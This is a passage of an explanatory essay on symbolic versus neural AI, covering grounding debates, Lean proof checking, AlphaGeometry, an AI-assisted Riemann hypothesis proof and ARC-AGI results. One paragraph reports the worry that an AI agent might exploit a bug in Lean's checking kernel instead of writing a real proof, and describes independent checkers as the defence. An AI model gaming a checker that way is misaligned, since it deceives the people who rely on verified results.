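Researchers use the word "symbolic" inconsistently. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) contrasts a positional mechanism, which retrieves an item by its place in a list (such as "the second pair"), with a symbolic one, which uses what the question names to retrieve an item. It found the positional mechanism in models trained only on text and the symbolic one in models also trained on images. Assouel and colleagues, by contrast, consider an index symbol-like because it ignores what the object is.

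These findings give Nilsson's prediction some support, since roles and bindings explain what the models do and predict how they respond to interference. The evidence is still narrow, because Taylor Webb co-wrote the Llama study, the training experiments and two of the studies of pictures. Cui and colleagues provide a useful check, since they are a different group and found similar indices in several families of models.

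### The dispute over grounding

In Llama, role A leads to the token "fish", but nothing connects that token to actual fish. Harnad asked about this missing connection between symbols and things in 1990. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) argues that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes because it has no direct sensorimotor grounding. He also admits that nobody can explain how it does so well without that grounding. He suspects that language itself contains regularities that become useful only at the scale of these models.

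Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it:

1. People connect words to the world by perceiving and acting, and by having to justify what they assert.
2. The texts they write preserve the results.
3. A language model learns patterns in these texts and has no contact of its own with the world. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital of France.
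4. The model's output becomes a statement about the world only when a person interprets it.

They also define when an answer is sound. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of statements that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and otherwise it is a hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy. So did a customer service chatbot that wrote correct computer code, because nothing in the company's help texts supported it. The definition therefore measures support from a chosen set of texts, not truth. It also doesn't establish that a model lacks grounding, since a person with no access to the relevant texts could fail in the same way.

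The third step is the weakest when a model has a camera. Floridi and colleagues treat a digital picture as one more human-made representation, so they think that images and robot sensors enrich the model's material without grounding it. But a live picture depends on the scene whether or not anyone has described it. If somebody replaces a red block with a green one, the picture changes, and the model's answer usually changes too. Floridi and colleagues themselves list reliable information from the world as one kind of grounding. They reply that a machine only processes representations, while people have experience. But human eyes also send the brain signals, so they need to explain what experience adds. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether a machine with rich enough senses and movement could be grounded.

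In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad agrees that language models are ungrounded but gives a different reason. He calls the link between people and the world in Floridi and colleagues' scheme a "pale abstraction", because grounding requires doing the right thing with the right kind of thing. A learner must learn its first categories directly, by trial, error and correction, before it can learn others from definitions, as in his zebra example. Studies of dictionaries suggest that as few as 1,000 directly learned words might be enough to define all the rest.

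In Harnad's view, language models have not grounded even those first words, so they cannot learn from definitions in this way. He calls their success cheating because they draw on almost everything people have written. But he allows that a robot with human abilities to perceive and act could be grounded. He also points out that an ungrounded source can teach a grounded learner. Harnad's standard is now stricter than in his 1990 sketch, where a network only learned to name what it received through the senses.

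Other philosophers and researchers think language models already have some meaning of their own. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. Floridi and colleagues answer that in people those relations rest on perception and social practice. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding and concentrate on reference, the ability to pick out particular things in the world. They think training on human feedback might give a model's internal states this ability, and that training on text alone might do so in limited domains. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues more modestly that neither a lack of grounding nor a lack of symbolic structure rules these models out as models of how people understand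 language.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments showing that models use a scene to choose a word. The data included transcripts of conversations with children, and tokens describing the surroundings were kept separate from tokens for what people say. A matching scene made the corresponding word easier to predict than would be expected from how often the two occurred together. Certain attention heads in the middle layers carried information about the scene to the position where the model predicts the word, and disabling some of them made its predictions worse. But when the scene is itself a written description, the model is only connecting text to other text, as Floridi and colleagues would expect.

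Newell and Simon's definition of designation requires less than Harnad does. A model that names the colour of a block in front of a camera meets the definition, at least when it binds the colour to the right block, because its answer depends on that block. If a model is trained only on text, its answers depend on the world through the people who wrote the text. If France moved its capital to Lyon, such a model would keep answering "Paris" until somebody gave it newer text.

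## Networks that write proofs and programs for exact checkers

Outdated text does less harm in mathematics, where a proved theorem stays true. Mathematicians have formal languages in which a computer can check every step of an argument. People supply the language and its rules, a neural network writes in it, and an ordinary program accepts or rejects the result. This program stays exact, whereas DeepProbLog and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner had to turn their logic into smooth calculations so that a network could learn through it. The program checks only what the network wrote, so the result does not depend on whether the network contains symbol-like circuits.

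### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The blocks from the first example show how it works. Two rules about "on" and "above" implied that if a is on b and b is on c, then a is above c. In Lean, where ∀ means "for all", the theorem and its proof look like this:

```
theorem a_above_c (Block : Type) (On Above : Block → Block → Prop)
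    (a b c : Block)
    (rule1 : ∀ x y, On x y → Above x y)
    (rule2 : ∀ x y z, Above x y → Above y z → Above x z)
    (h1 : On a b) (h2 : On b c) : Above a c := by
  have h3 := rule1 a b h1
  have h4 := rule1 b c h2
  exact rule2 a b c h3 h4
```

Everything before "by" is the statement, which lists the assumptions and ends with the conclusion, Above a c. The last three lines are the proof.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so a rule works like a function. Given two blocks and a proof that the first is on the second, rule1 returns a proof that the first is above the second. The first line of the proof uses it to get h3, a proof of Above a b, and the second line gets h4, a proof of Above b c. The third line passes both to rule2, which returns the proof of Above a c that the theorem requires.

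If the last line had h4 and h3 in the wrong order, Lean would reject the proof, because h4 proves Above b c and rule2 requires a proof of Above a b in that position. A human reader would probably notice the slip and read on. The check doesn't depend on what "above" means, so the same proof is valid if On stands for "is a parent of" and Above for "is an ancestor of".

Lean can also search for routine steps by itself. In an example on the Lean website, the single command "grind" proves that if two whole numbers satisfy three given inequalities, they satisfy a fourth. Every proof, whether found by a person or a program, must pass a final check by the kernel, a small part of Lean.

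The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug.

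One of these checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the AI model Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The software that compiles and runs con-leche could still have bugs, so Lean also includes a version written in another programming language.

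No checker can determine whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The attempted statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false and so can't be proved, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

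A true statement that is weaker than advertised is more dangerous than a false one, because a checker will accept its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. The Xena blog reports that in around 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. As with a car's red_light concept, someone has to compare the formal symbols with what they are supposed to stand for.

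### AlphaGeometry: a network that proposes points

In January 2024, when language models were still poor at long proofs, Trieu Trinh and colleagues introduced AlphaGeometry, which combined a small language model with a symbolic deduction engine for plane geometry. The engine applied geometric rules and solved equations between angles, lengths and ratios until it could deduce nothing new. But many olympiad problems require adding a point that the problem doesn't mention, and there are endless ways to add one.

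Suppose the task is to prove that if a triangle has AB = AC, its angles at B and C are equal. The language model might propose adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that the three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine still could not finish the proof, the language model would propose another point.

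Trinh and colleagues created the training data without human proofs. They generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced each conclusion back to the parts of the diagram it depended on. Any point that was needed for the proof but was not part of the conclusion became an example of an auxiliary point. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used auxiliary points.

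| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written advice on adding points | 18 |
| Engine with the language model | 25 |

The 30 problems came from International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000, and an average gold medallist would have solved about 26 of them. The engine did nearly all the deduction, while the network supplied suggestions of a kind that people had tried to generate with hand-written rules, with less success. People had translated the problems into the engine's language, which could not express about a quarter of the olympiads' geometry problems.

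Later in 2024, Google DeepMind combined an improved AlphaGeometry with AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in Lean and learned from whether Lean's checker accepted them. Together, the two systems scored at silver-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum settles on a finite value, and which mathematicians extend to other complex numbers s. The places where the function equals zero determine how closely the count of primes follows a smooth estimate. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis puts them all on one line:

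if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had improved a bound on how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. In September, Claude formalized an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic stressed that the novelty was the checking.

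On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he set the direction of combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

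Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem, which uses functions that are zero several times over at the same point. This has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected other mathematicians to find this astonishing.

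It is unclear how far another mathematician would have got with the same model. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) attributes Alpöge's results partly to skill in using AI and partly to better models and more computing power, but cannot say how much each contributed.

The checkers had no part in finding these ideas. They established that the 17 million lines prove the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified this the next day after confirming four things:

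1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including con-leche.

Nobody had to read Alpöge's code to find out what it proved, because people had already written the theory of the zeta function and the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Reading the code at one line per second would take 197 days without a break. Con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to the log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

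A compiled Lean file can still contain an unproved assumption, so the checkers also listed every axiom the theorem depends on and found only Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted this version too.

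Checking the proof took at most a day, but understanding it takes much longer. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen intermediate statements that it did not prove.

### Finding rules in coloured grids

In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a system has to find the rule itself, whereas the Riemann hypothesis came with an exact statement. François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test how well a system handles new problems. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the system has to apply the same change to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which might involve moving, counting or comparing shapes, but most people can solve most of the puzzles.

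This is the closest to perception of the cases with exact checkers. It is much easier than reading a photograph, because each cell has one of ten colours and there are no shadows. The system still has to decide which cells form an object and whether its colour, size or position matters.

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how well a program could do without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot (2026), searches for short programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids. It changes and recombines a population of candidates, using hand-written pattern-matchers to suggest promising steps. It ranks the candidates by how well they compress the examples, balancing each program's length against its mistakes.

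An invented example shows the trade-off. Listing the colours in three 10 × 10 grids takes about 997 bits, since each of the 300 cells can be any of ten colours. If the language has 64 operations, naming one, such as "mirror", takes 6 bits. If mirroring gets all but two cells right, correcting those two takes about 23 more bits, for a total of about 29. A two-operation program that gets every cell right takes only 12 bits, so it is preferred to both mirroring with corrections and memorising the grids.

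AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, using 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. That roughly matched the leading competition entries of 2025. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural system that won that year, the combined system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the site that hosts the competition. The neural system had won with 24.03%, but on a private set of puzzles, so the difference only roughly measures what AlexNot added. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

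Small neural networks have reached similar scores without hand-written operations. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer trained from scratch that solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

Much larger language models have since outperformed all of these. They had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1 by the end of 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026 scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In that entry, several copies of an open language model wrote programs in separate workspaces and ran them on the examples.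 A further step inspected their solutions and revised the answers.

Running a program on the examples is an exact check, but it shows much less than a Lean proof. If the red shape moves in every example and is also the largest, "move the red shape" and "move the largest shape" both pass, but they give different answers on a new grid where the largest shape is blue. Reasoning shortcuts involve the same ambiguity, which only more examples or a good sense of which rules people tend to choose can resolve.

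ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the pairs with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep between moves. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its reasoning.

| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
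|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no change to the network. Part of what looks like a lack of reasoning ability may therefore be a lack of memory.

These models also play in a way that resembles symbolic AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Latplan and the Apperception Engine also learned how a puzzle works, but researchers had designed the form of their rules in advance.

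### Whose success is it?

Belle and Marcus argue that neuro-symbolic AI is the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, and they reject the idea that "scaling is all you need". They count a language model with a code interpreter as neuro-symbolic, so the Riemann proof and the leading ARC-AGI-2 entries support their case. These systems got exact results by writing in symbolic languages, and a symbolic program checked the proof.

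Advocates of scaling can describe the same events as a success of learning. They can point out that Lean has existed since 2013 and that what changed was the network. On this view, Lean is a tool, and a network that learns to use it is no more a hybrid than a mathematician who does. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives the historical argument that in chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that benefit from more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. But Sutton included search among these general methods, and search was central to symbolic AI from the start.

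Part of the disagreement is about what "neuro-symbolic" means. Mättas and colleagues exclude mere tool use, so many of these systems would not qualify under their definition. The rest of the disagreement is about what the symbolic part contributes, and experiments could measure that.

One experiment would give a model new theorems to prove and let it use Lean in only half of its attempts, with the same computing budget for each. Lean would check all the final proofs. Access to Lean can be expected to make a difference on long proofs. If a network gets each step right 99.99% of the time and one mistake ruins the proof, it will get about 90% of 1,000-step proofs right, but only one in 22,000 proofs of 100,000 steps. A checker lets it find and repair each mistake. If the model did nearly as well without Lean, it must have learned to catch its own mistakes, which would favour the advocates of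 scaling. If its success rate without Lean collapsed as proofs grew longer, the result would favour Belle and Marcus, as well as Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires symbol manipulation.

Researchers could also add a hand-built solver such as AlexNot to networks of increasing strength and check whether it solves the puzzles each network misses. It seems to have helped the 2025 winner, but it can add little to a system that already solves 91% of the puzzles. If its contribution disappears as networks improve, that particular symbolic component was a substitute for learning.

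It also matters who created the symbolic language and the checker. People designed Lean, but GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for the games, and Claude wrote a checker under supervision. If networks regularly build such languages and checkers when nobody provides them, Belle and Marcus may be right that reliable reasoning needs symbols, while their opponents are right that people don't have to build the symbols in. But if networks do this only after training on large amounts of human-written code and logic, people still supplied much of the symbolic part through the data.

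The hardest test for these models is outside mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. No program can check a wedding plan line by line, and many of its requirements are never written down. Scaling will have achieved more than its critics expected if models become as dependable at such tasks as they are at proofs. But if they remain dependable only where an exact checker exists, much of their success is due to the checker.
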